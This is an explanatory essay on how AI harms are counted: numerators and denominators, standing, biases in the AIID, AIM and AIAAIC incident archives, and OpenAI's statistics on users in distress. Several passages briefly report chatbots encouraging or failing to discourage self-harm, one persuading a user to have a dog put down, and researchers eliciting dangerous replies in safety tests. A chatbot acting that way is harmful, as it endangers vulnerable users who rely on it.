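# Whose losses get counted in reporting on AI incidents and harms

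## What goes into a count of AI harm

Figures on harm from artificial intelligence come from several sources. Volunteers and editors archive news stories about AI systems that went wrong, regulators collect crash filings and fraud complaints, companies publish numbers about their own users, and researchers produce estimates from the data the others release. The resulting figures include both totals and rates. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that there is no agreed method for analysing them or comparing one year with the next.

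Anyone who counts AI harms has to make the same few choices. The inclusion rule defines which events qualify. The unit of count is the thing being counted, such as an episode, an image, a conversation, a victim or a death. Together they determine the numerator, the number of harmful events or people harmed. To get a rate, the analyst divides the numerator by a denominator, such as the number of users, messages, miles or residents. Every count also covers some place and period, even where nobody has stated them.

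US fraud statistics show how much these choices can change a count. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how many US residents lose money to investment scams that use deepfakes, meaning fake video, images or voices made with AI. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud. About 4,400 of them mentioned AI, while about 62,000 concerned a kind of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The choice of which complaints to include can therefore change the count fourteenfold. Neither count is obviously wrong, because a victim may never learn that the face on the screen was synthetic, and a scammer can run the same scam without AI. The unit also matters, since complaints of investment fraud rose by about half between 2024 and 2025, while the dollars lost rose by about a third. The AI Incident Database (AIID),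 a public archive of submitted reports that human editors check, held 21 matching entries for 2025. The researchers had a language model estimate how many victims those entries represented, and it gave a range of 23 to 970,166.

Problems with location and date are less obvious. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, draws on archives that rely heavily on English-language reporting, and it does not record the country of each case. The paper cautions against reading its figures as global. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), archives typically file an incident under the date of the report, which can be days or months after the event.

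### Three quantities in one number

Even with all those choices fixed, a raw count is hard to read. It mixes how readily people notice and report harm, how widely the system is in use, and how often its use causes harm. Mengesha and colleagues call the scale of use "exposure", and define it as the opportunity for harm to occur. As a rough formula:

reported cases = share of cases reported × exposure × harm per unit of exposure

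People may report only a small share of harms. US Federal Trade Commission research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, suggests that only about 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that still holds, there are around twenty victims for every one who complains.

The share of AI incidents that gets reported changes over time, which distorts trends in the count. A low but constant share would do little damage, because it cancels when the analyst divides one year's count by another's. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares an index of AI incidents with AI usage, describes how public attention brings in more reports as usage grows, while later each failure may attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes using Google search interest to correct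 for changes in attention, so that a burst of publicity isn't mistaken for a rise in harm. Search interest is a crude proxy for what editors choose to print, but using it is probably better than assuming that attention never changes.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company sells a face-matching service to the police. In one year, 1,000 officers use it to run 1,000,000 searches. They make 500 arrests after a match, and 10 of those are wrongful because the face belonged to somebody else.

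If a million searches lead to 500 arrests and ten of those are wrongful, the rate of wrongful arrest is 0.001% per search and 2% per arrest. Both rates are correct, though they differ by a factor of 2,000. An engineer tuning the matching software might reasonably want the rate per search. A defence lawyer with a client in custody after a match needs the rate per arrest, because the searches that led to no arrest have no bearing on whether this client is the right person. A count of harm to users would be zero, because the users are the police officers and none of them was harmed.

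Suppose the service grows, and in its second year officers run 2,000,000 searches and make 15 wrongful arrests. Suppose also that newspapers covered 3 of the 10 cases in the first year and 9 of the 15 in the second. An archive of news stories would show cases tripling, although wrongful arrests rose by only half and the rate per search fell by a quarter. In the formula, exposure doubled, the share of cases covered by the press doubled from 30% to 60%, and harm per search fell to three-quarters of its earlier level, so the number of reported cases rose by a factor of 2 × 2 × 0.75 = 3.

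The people arrested may also have dependants, such as children and elderly parents, who lose support when the wages stop. If the ten from the first year have 15 dependants between them, including the dependants raises the numerator from 10 to 25. Dividing 25 by the 500 arrests gives 5%, but this is not a share of the people arrested, because the dependants are not among the 500. Calculating a proper rate for dependants requires the total number of people who depend on any of the 500, which neither the company nor the police would have much reason to collect.

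Real cases come with far less information. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many Americans are wrongfully arrested each year because of facial-recognition errors, and called the trend "unclassifiable". Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches over several years, but there is no systematic inventory of searches by state and local police, who run most of them. Only a handful of wrongful arrests become known each year. *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*, from the Georgia branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, describes a Ms. Williams, who lost her job over such an arrest and is still trying to recover five years later. It also refers to at least thirteen other publicly known cases. A tally of wrongful arrests counts each one once, even when it also harms dependants. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* mentions a North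 Carolina man who spent three months in jail after an incorrect match and lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges.

### Standing

Whether those children belong in the numerator is a version of an older question in economics. An analyst doing a cost-benefit analysis of a project or law must decide whose gains and losses to count before adding them up. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, called the right to be counted "standing", by analogy with the legal right to bring a case before a court. They thought that analysts gave it too little attention, and listed foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses, criminals, future generations and nonhuman entities among the difficult cases.

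A person can have standing in more than one way. They may take part in the decision, an analyst may count their preferences (or their welfare, if they cannot express preferences), or someone they did not choose may represent them. The children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* are represented in this last way. The source for every incident is a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and no child's own account appears.

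Standing, or whose losses count, can greatly change an estimate of harm, as the social cost of carbon shows. The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, and US agencies have used it to weigh regulations. *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, compares two official estimates from the same economic models. At a discount rate of 3%, a ton emitted in 2020 costs $50 if analysts count damage across the world and $7 if they count only damage to the United States.

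Gayer and Viscusi (2014), in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Benefits*, defend the narrower count. They argue that standard practice sums benefits over the citizens who bear a policy's cost, and that American environmental statutes mostly refer to the nation's own health and welfare. They would still have analysts report effects on non-citizens separately. Clark (2025) went further in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, a White House memo. He told agencies to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires otherwise, and expected them to need dollar estimates in "few to none" of cases.

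Economists have long argued over whether cost-benefit analysis should count effects across a border. Dobes (2017) reviews the debate in *A Cross-Border Perspective on 'Standing' in Cost-Benefit Analysis*. William Trumbull saw nothing about borders that required analysts to ignore effects on the other side. Whittington and MacRae responded by asking how far past the border analysts should count. Richard Zerbe, who wanted legal rights to determine whose effects count, advised separate calculations wherever those rights are unclear. Dobes is unconvinced by this advice, at least for projects near a state line, because two calculations don't help a decision-maker choose which result to accept.

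That objection is weaker against a count of harm, which does not have to end in a single verdict for or against a project. The argument from who pays also applies poorly here. It explains why a city might ignore visitors' enjoyment of its parks, but the ten people in the invented example suffered a loss without having bought anything.

After deciding whose losses count, analysts must still decide which of those losses to include. Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, count only damage to the United States. Their estimates for a ton emitted in 2030 range from $10 to $65 based on lost economic output, and from $46 to $99 once the researchers add deaths from changing temperatures and wildfire smoke. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis*, ask analysts to specify the jurisdiction, the people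 within it who have standing, and which of those people's preferences count.

### Non-users, people abroad and indirect victims

Counts of AI harm can easily leave out three groups of people. Non-users are harmed by a system they did not choose to use, as all ten people in the invented example were. People abroad live outside the country whose regulators, courts or press do the counting. Indirect victims suffer a loss because someone else was harmed, or through a side effect such as pollution.

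Different ways of counting harm leave out different people. A company that measures harm per user leaves out non-users. A national reporting rule may exclude harm outside the country. A count of arrests doesn't separately record the harm to an arrested man's daughter.

One person can be in all three situations at once. Suppose one of the ten used to send part of his wages each month to his mother in another country. She had no contact with the software, local statistics don't cover her, and her loss comes entirely through her son's arrest. An analyst would have to widen the population, the place and the unit all at once to count her.

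### Writing the question down

Mengesha and colleagues propose a template that makes such choices explicit, which the analyst fills in before looking at any data: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The subject is who or what is at risk, the opportunity is what exposes them to harm, and the risk event is the harm to be counted. Doctors use a similar formula to frame questions about treatments. For the invented service's first year, the template produces at least four well-formed questions.

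| Question | Numerator | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among searches that officers run, how many lead to a wrongful arrest per year? | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| Among people whom police arrest after a match, how many are the wrong person per year? | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Among officers who use the service, how many come to harm per year? | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Among dependants of people whom police arrest after a match, how many lose support through a wrongful arrest per year? | 15 | unknown | none |

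The template does not determine whose losses should count. The question about officers fits it as well as the others do, and a company could answer that question truthfully and publish a count of zero. But a reader who sees the question written out can tell at once that it is about officers. The template also has no separate field for place, so the analyst has to remember to include the country in the subject.

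Once the question is fixed, the researchers estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare how fast each has grown. They prefer direct measurements, then combinations of partial sources, then expert judgement. If the top of the experts' plausible range is more than a hundred times the bottom, they decline to answer. The method often fails for deliberate harms, because attackers do not report how many people they have tried to defraud. The number of scam victims can be divided by the roughly 249 million American adults who use the internet, but that denominator barely changes from year to year and does not measure how many of them a scammer approached.

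### When to use a rate and when a total

A per-use rate is the right measure for judging whether a product is getting safer, or which of two products is more dangerous. Imagine a rival face-matching service with 10,000 searches and 2 wrongful arrests. Its total is a fifth of the first company's, but each search is twenty times as likely to lead to a wrongful arrest. Police who compared the two services by their totals would choose the more dangerous one.

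Reported crashes involving self-driving cars have risen in total, while the estimated rate per mile has fallen. Reports to the US road-safety regulator of crashes that caused injury or, more often, property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from industry figures that the miles driven grew much faster, from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from around 9.4 to 5.4. They find the same pattern for chatbot conversations about self-harm. They call this pattern "mitigating" but caution that it can occur alongside large and growing harm. They add that a full analysis would subtract any harm the technology prevents, such as crashes that human drivers would have had on the same roads.

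Rates also have a weakness, because anyone who controls the denominator can lower them. If the face-matching company began counting every automatic re-run of an old search, it could double its reported searches and halve its rate, even though the number of people arrested would still be ten.

The total is the right measure for deciding how much help victims need. In the invented example, a legal-aid office has to find lawyers, back pay and counselling for ten clients and their families in the first year, and for fifteen clients and their families in the second. The office needs a bigger budget in the second year even though the rate per search fell by a quarter.

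## Incident databases built from news reports

Totalling losses requires a list of cases, and for most kinds of AI harm the main public list comes from the news. Researchers mostly draw on three archives. Human editors run the AI Incident Database (AIID). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which sorts news articles automatically. The AIAAIC Repository ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") also relies on people, and it includes disputes about AI as well as incidents.

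### How a news story becomes an entry

An AIID entry starts when someone fills in a public web form, usually with a link to a news article and occasionally with a court filing, an academic paper or a social media post. An editor then decides whether the submission describes an incident. The archive's guidance sets a fairly low bar, asking for a "plausible argument" that harm occurred (Richards, Benn and Zilka, *From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). If the event is new to the archive, the editor opens an incident with its own number. Otherwise, the editor attaches the article to the existing number, which is meant to join separate reports of one event (*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, 2020). The entry also names the alleged developer, the organisation that deployed the system and the people harmed. In March 2025 the archive held 962 incidents based on 4,743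 reports, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident.

Incidents can take years to appear in these databases. In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database showed a new entry about a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife. The local television story behind it dates from October 2022. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched incidents from all three archives to company filings. Where both dates were known, the median gap between the start of a harm and the date an archive gave it was 117 days, and for a quarter of the incidents it was more than 485.

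A small number of people make most of the submissions to the AIID. By May 2026 it had received 5,866, and Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors made 4,932 of them, or 84%. An unknown number of anonymous contributors made the other 934. Most contributors come across an article while reading and send it in, though some set up keyword alerts. This is passive reporting, meaning the database collects only the cases that someone chooses to report.

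Even among the named contributors, a few people submit much of the material. Agarwal and Nene (2025), two Indian researchers who submitted an incident to both the AIID and the AIAAIC to compare how they handled it, found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that four people had supplied about half of the AIID's incidents. The most prolific submitters are current or former editors of the archive, so the person who judges a case may be the one who found it, or a colleague. One of them told Richards and colleagues that a search for more articles on an incident ends when new ones stop adding anything interesting or time runs out.

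The AIM relies on software instead of contributors. A commercial-style news platform groups articles about the same AI-related event into clusters, and language models label each cluster an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. The system processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles published further apart may end up as separate events. A fatal crash, an arrest a week later and a trial the following year could become three entries. The models also fail to filter out what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, which are articles about a trend or a general danger instead of one event.

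Incident counts drawn from news reports can be severely inflated. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIM for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives, three cases remained, with four people harmed. A researcher who took the 77 entries at face value would be counting news coverage rather than incidents. Checking the entries is also laborious, because the AIM limits downloads to 100 results at a time.

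The AIAAIC's procedure is close to the AIID's. Anyone can send in a case, reviewers check it before publication, and nobody is rewarded for reporting. Unlike the AIID, the AIAAIC does not name its contributors.

### Three definitions of an incident

The AIID accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and involves an AI system, so it includes an entry on self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by AIID editors, classes this event as a near harm. The AIM would presumably class it as a hazard, because its definition of an incident requires that harm occurred. In other respects, the AIM's definition is broader. It includes harm that AI causes indirectly, and it covers a "circumstance or series of events" as well as a single event.

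The AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event that has become public, which, read strictly, excludes anything that builds up slowly. But the repository also accepts controversies, so it holds cases that the other two might reject. Agarwal and Nene cite an AIAAIC entry on scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions. They judge that it fails the OECD's definition because it concerns authors' ethics and the screening of papers.

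| | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds a case | Volunteers and editors | A news platform | Anyone who submits one |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | Human reviewers |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm | Direct or indirect harm, with hazards listed separately | Sudden public events, plus controversies |
| Size | 1,460 incidents (May 2026) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (May 2026) | 905 incidents (May 2024) |

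All three databases have probably grown since. The newest AIID entry in September 2026 was number 1697, but entry numbers are a poor guide to the total. The AIAAIC's numbering had passed 1,400 when it held 905 incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) worked with 1,478 AIAAIC entries. Allmendinger and colleagues provide the best single figure for the three together. In September 2026, they screened the AIM's reports for actual harm, merged duplicates across the archives and counted 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 were in the AIID or the AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 were only in the AIM.

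### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. An event has to pass all six, so disadvantages multiply. As an invented example, suppose a harm to a well-connected Londoner has an 80% chance of passing each filter, and a harm to a farm worker in rural Bolivia has a 40% chance. The database would then hold about 26% of the harms to Londoners and 0.4% of the harms to farm workers, a 64-fold gap produced by a twofold disadvantage at each filter.

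Before a harm can be reported, somebody has to be able to notice it. One entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) concerns an allegation that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. No viewer could have seen this from their own screen, because the pattern appears only when viewers are compared. People go uncounted when a harm is spread thinly across thousands of them, or when the harm is that something didn't happen, such as not being offered an interview.

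Others know they have lost something but not that AI was involved, so they don't attribute the loss to it. An Australian woman whose medical record falsely said she took illegal drugs could trace the error to transcription software, partly because her doctor's practice had asked for her consent to use it. If the practice hadn't asked, she might well have blamed the doctor. Paeth and colleagues add that attribution is difficult even for experts, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the AI system.

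To be counted, a harm must then leave a record that survives. Richards and colleagues follow the case of a New Jersey high school where students circulated fake nude images of female classmates. The police never recovered an image, and the evidence consisted of what students and staff remembered seeing in private group chats. The case is still among the best documented in the AIID, because parents organised meetings, wrote up their dealings with the school and involved the local council and then the press. Families with less time or confidence could suffer the same harm without anyone recording it.

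Disclosure depends on whoever holds the record. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that companies have little reason to publicise faults they find while designing or testing a product. Employees and students who use AI against the rules hide it, and governments may suppress incidents connected with terrorism. The databases therefore miss people whose only evidence is held by an organisation that doesn't want to disclose it, and they may also miss people who signed a settlement.

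Language and country matter most at capture, when an archive picks up a published report. The AIID's capture depends on what roughly a hundred people read, and the AIM's depends on what one news platform collects.

The last filter, scope, removes reports that don't fit the definition. It often removes slow harms because they have no specific date. Li and colleagues cite global warming and the gradual loss of human creativity as harms that become measurable only over months or years. They found so few environmental harms among 499 incidents that they left the category out of one of their charts.

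*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* sorted 1,331 incidents involving children from the archives using a list of possible harms prepared in advance. None went under desensitisation, air pollution or energy consumption, all of which do harm slowly. The empty categories more likely reflect what makes news than how rare the harms are, at least for harms to the mind. The paper says that dependency and subtle persuasion "accumulate privately" and seldom produce an event to report.

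### Country and language

Agarwal and Nene analyzed the AIAAIC archive in May 2024 and found that 424 of its 905 incidents (46.9%) concerned the United States alone. Britain had 59, China 53, India 21 and Canada 18. India has roughly four times as many people as the United States, so per resident the archive held about eighty times as many American incidents as Indian ones.

Part of that gap must be real, because Americans had more contact with AI products in those years and American companies built many of them. Nobody has measured exposure by country in a way that would allow a comparison, so the size of that part is unknown. The country field is also ambiguous, because it records either where an incident originated or where it mainly took effect. An entry marked "USA" may describe an American product that harmed somebody in Manila.

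The AIID's sources are skewed in the same way. By May 2024 the *Guardian* had supplied 143 of its reports, more than any other outlet, followed by the *Verge*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. The eight leading outlets were all British, American or international news organisations that publish in English. Richards and colleagues say that the archive's media reports are almost exclusively in English. Some contributors now use machine translation and language models to find reports in other languages. One of the newest entries in September 2026, for example, was based on a German-language Swiss article about a student who had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on three five-year-old boys in Zürich.

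Incident databases do sometimes include distant and diffuse harms. Allmendinger and colleagues discuss a November 2024 incident in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The sites had no say in the software, but an archive still recorded the harm, perhaps partly because the victims were journalists. Even so, Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the merged archives over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

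Indian researchers have done much of the work on what these databases miss. Agarwal and Nene find that the databases under-represent developing countries and whole sectors, such as telecommunications and electricity supply, where a failure could affect millions of people who would never think of it as an AI incident. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, likewise argues that voluntary, general-purpose archives will probably under-report failures in critical infrastructure. It proposes adding AI incidents to India's existing telecoms rules, since the country has no general AI law that could require reports.

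A survey of the press itself has the same limitation. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared mainly English-language coverage of AI risks in six countries. It covered no outlets in Latin America and notes that it may have missed local views in South Africa and India published in other languages. A comparison of English-language papers will not show whether newspapers in Hindi, Zulu or Spanish report different harms.

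It was even harder to link victims to countries when Agarwal and Nene examined the databases. The AIID listed the people harmed but had no field for the country. The AIAAIC recorded the country, but only paying members could see its data on harm.

### Do non-users drop out?

Evidence on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, suggests that news archives do not neglect people who never used the system that harmed them. It would be reasonable to expect otherwise, because a non-user may not have the account, message history or company to complain to that a user has.

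Li and colleagues took every such case they could find in the AIID and the AIAAIC, a total of 499. They left out the AIM because software curates it and its definition is broader. Two of the researchers coded each incident by hand, recording up to two groups that it harmed. They separated people and organisations who had dealt with the system directly and intentionally from those who had not. The second category consisted of individuals depicted or deceived by someone else, outside organisations, communities and society at large. Most incidents harmed those in the second category. The most common cause was malicious use, which contributed to 198 incidents, often through a deepfake made to defraud, humiliate or mislead.

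An earlier study found the opposite. In *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024), Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the vast majority harmed the person interacting directly with the system, and most of the harm was not malicious.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology. A driver-assistance system that fails tends to hurt the driver, whereas an image generator can hurt the person in the picture even when it works exactly as its user wishes. They cite another study that also found that most harms from speech generators fell on people other than the user.

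This explanation is convincing but probably incomplete. Richards and colleagues also covered AI of all kinds, in 962 AIID incidents, and found users harmed in only 35% of them. Members of the public, whom they define as people harmed in ordinary civic life that they cannot opt out of, were harmed in 39%, and vulnerable individuals in 34%, with some overlap between the groups. By 2025 the archive held more deepfakes than before, which would lower the share of users. Definitions may matter just as much. Richards and colleagues have a separate category for people who must deal with an AI system to get something else, such as job applicants. A study that treated job applicants as interacting with the hiring software would find many more harmed users in the same articles.

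So the databases do not leave out non-users as a group. A woman whose neighbour makes a fake nude of her is a non-user, and the archives are good at capturing cases like hers, which are recent, shocking and easy to explain. Of the five newest entries on the AIID's front page in September 2026, four described harm to people who had no part in using the system. The fifth concerned the Australian patient, who had agreed to let her doctor use it.

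Li and colleagues may have overstated the majority of non-users among those harmed. They suspect that the press over-reports deepfake impersonation. They also think that some slow harms, such as psychological addiction and the decline of critical thinking, may fall mainly on users and seldom surface as incidents. The people missing from the databases, both users and non-users, are those whose losses are slow, shared or invisible.

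Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, about a third. They include a case from the Spanish town of Almendralejo, where students used an app to make nude images of girls who had never used it. Victims like these are well represented as cases, but the study includes no child's own words. It also depends heavily on one archive, the AIM, which supplied 1,143 of the incidents, while 141 came from the AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The study did not record whether each harmed child had used the system, so the number of non-users is unknown.

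### One entry can hold one victim or thousands

All three archives count events, and an event can have any number of victims. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for entries on chatbots and self-harm and found 12 for 2025. Six were about individual people, three described safety tests in which researchers got a chatbot to give dangerous replies, and three were composite narratives. A language model estimated that the 12 entries together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of these came from two of the composites, one of which was based on a company's statement about its own users.

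Editors have to decide which events to count as a single incident. The AIID gives many Tesla crashes their own entries, but it also has one entry for a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents, because the reporting didn't distinguish them. A Russian disinformation campaign aimed at Latin America is one entry, as is the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between recording such a case as one incident and recording a separate incident for each family.

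*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) partly addresses this by proposing that databases list a "variant" when the same system causes a similar harm for the same reasons as a known incident. Variants are quicker to record than full incidents, which helps because a chatbot with millions of users can repeat one mistake thousands of times. But somebody still has to notice and submit each one.

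Severity scales grade the harm in each entry. The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the AIID's incidents by type of risk and severity of harm, which distinguishes a death from an offensive mistranslation where a plain count would treat them as equal. The AIID also hosts a scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. By late 2024, annotators had applied the scheme to 214 of more than 750 incidents.

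A severity grade can be no more accurate than the news article it is based on. Agarwal and Nene found it hard to judge severity from the information in the AIID and the AIAAIC. Paeth and colleagues report that annotators still disagreed after several rounds of clearer definitions, in part because of their different cultural and personal backgrounds. They also report that it is often impossible to know whether an intangible harm occurred. When Li and colleagues lacked the facts, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the case as though the decision had been wrong. Grading also cannot account for harm to people who are missing from the databases. If those people suffer mostly slow or intangible harm, a severity-weighted total could lean further towards crashes and deaths than a simple count does.

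### The editors' case for an imperfect archive

Paeth and colleagues, who have worked on these problems for years, argue that uncertainty is no reason to stop recording incidents. Some facts would be missing even if the law required companies to report, because a company may not have logged what its system did or may not know how a customer had altered it. Aviation and cybersecurity have kept incident records for decades under similar uncertainty. An archive can label uncertain findings, as one of the AIID's classification schemes does by marking each finding about the cause of a failure as either known or potential.

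The archive's founders also had a different purpose from the researchers who use it now. They wanted engineers and product managers to look up past failures and avoid repeating them, as the aviation industry does. For that purpose, one well-described case is useful even if a thousand similar ones are missing, and an accurate total matters little.

The AIID may not serve that purpose. Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that press reports seldom contain enough technical detail for an engineer to learn from. Since 2023 the editors have also tried to collect official responses from the companies involved. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports as responses, but 97% did not meet the archive's own definition. Most recorded the reactions of victims, legislators and other outsiders, or a company's remarks to a journalist. Richards and colleagues think the archive's value lies in these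 reports, as evidence of who demands an answer after a failure and who gets one.

Mengesha and colleagues defend the archives as a source of lower bounds on the true total. They consider even an archive that counts some incidents twice a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. That seems right for showing whether a harm happens at all, but much less useful for estimating how often. A lower bound of four people is compatible with ten victims or ten million. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the unseen cases from the overlap between separate lists, but the AIID and the AIM probably draw on much the same news.

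Better fields would help with cases the archives already catch. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* calls for compulsory reports that state the child's age band and whether the child had used the system or only appeared in its output. Agarwal and Nene want the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, to lead on common reporting standards that prioritize developing countries. Neither proposal would do much for harms that never become news stories. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that when a harm is very common, or too private for anyone to report, researchers need population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. They place chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm in this group.

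## OpenAI's figures on users in mental distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, show signs of mental distress in their conversations. The estimates appear in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post about changes to the chatbot's default model.

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (an abnormally high and driven mood). About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the number of weekly users at 800 million, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. With that many users,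 the percentages would equal about 560,000 people a week in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.05% (wider definition) |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.03% |

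The rows overlap, because one person can show several kinds of sign, so they do not add up to three million people.

OpenAI calls these conversations "extremely rare", while ABC7 News put "over 1 million people" in its headline. Both descriptions are fair readings of 0.15%. The problem looks even smaller when measured as a share of messages. Possible psychosis or mania is seven times as common among users as among messages, since a person in crisis may also ask about recipes and homework. But the number of messages affected can still be larger than the number of users. If the average user sent 20 messages a week (a number chosen only for illustration), 0.05% of messages would be 8 million a week.

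The two percentages on suicide also have different numerators. The percentage of users covers only explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the percentage of messages also covers implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI doesn't report the percentage of users who meet the wider definition, but it would be at least 0.15%.

A weekly rate doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total must lie between 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs every week, and 62 million, if they were different people each week. Where it falls in that range matters for planning services, because a small group in lasting crisis needs different help from a large group who each have one terrible week.

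### Signs of distress and harm

OpenAI's figures count signs of distress that the company detects in what people type. They do not measure whether a person later attempted suicide, whether a doctor would diagnose psychosis, or whether ChatGPT made matters better or worse. A user who tells ChatGPT about her suicide plans and then calls a crisis line on its advice is counted the same way as a user whom it encourages to act on them.

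OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every human society, so a product with enough users will have some who are in distress. That is correct, so the 1.2 million figure can't be read as the number of people ChatGPT has harmed. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT does no harm. Showing that would require data on how often similar people who don't use ChatGPT reach the same state, or on how the same users fared before they started using it.

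Comparing users with the general population is difficult because people already in distress may seek chatbots out, in which case a higher rate of distress among users would not be evidence against the product. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey from October 2025 in which 35% of American adults under 50 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) found estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users. They settled on about 27% but warned that researchers have no standard definitions.

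Detection errors can also severely distort figures for rare conditions. A study summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service, tested a language model that sorted public chatbot conversations by whether they concerned mental health. It identified 87% of the relevant conversations and correctly excluded 95% of the others. If software with the same error rates examined 100,000 users, of whom 150 showed signs of suicidal intent, it would identify about 131 of them and wrongly flag about 4,990 others. Only one flag in 39 would be correct, and the apparent rate would be 5.1% instead of 0.15%.

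OpenAI's system must be far more selective than that, or its figure could not be as low as 0.15%. Even so, if it wrongly flagged just one user in a thousand, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.15%. The company acknowledges that it tolerates some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that small differences in measurement can change the results a great deal. It doesn't publish what share of its flags are wrong or what share of real cases it misses. The true rate could therefore be lower or higher than the published one, and no detector can identify people who never type what they are feeling.

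OpenAI also warns in the post that its estimates "may change materially" as definitions and methods develop, and that future figures may not be comparable with these. A fall from 0.15% to 0.10%, for example, could mean that fewer users were in crisis or that OpenAI had tightened its definition.

OpenAI's most prominent claim was that its latest update had cut replies falling short of its standards by 65–80%. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu sets this claim beside a warning from Steven Adler, who led safety research at OpenAI until late 2024. Adler argues that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. The distress percentages are unflattering, which makes them somewhat more credible, but OpenAI chose when to release them and what to release with them.

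### An estimate of harmful replies

Mengesha and colleagues tried to use data on signs of distress to estimate harm. They asked in how many conversations a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support on those subjects. Nobody publishes that number, so they estimated it from OpenAI's percentages and several other sources.

The researchers first estimated how many people in the United States used chatbots each week. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, roughly 18% of them in the United States. Web traffic suggested that ChatGPT's share of chatbot use had fallen from about 75% to 60% over that period, so the researchers scaled up its American user numbers to include other chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly users at the start and 243 million at the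 end. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which meant about 51,000 conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end. The yearly totals were about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

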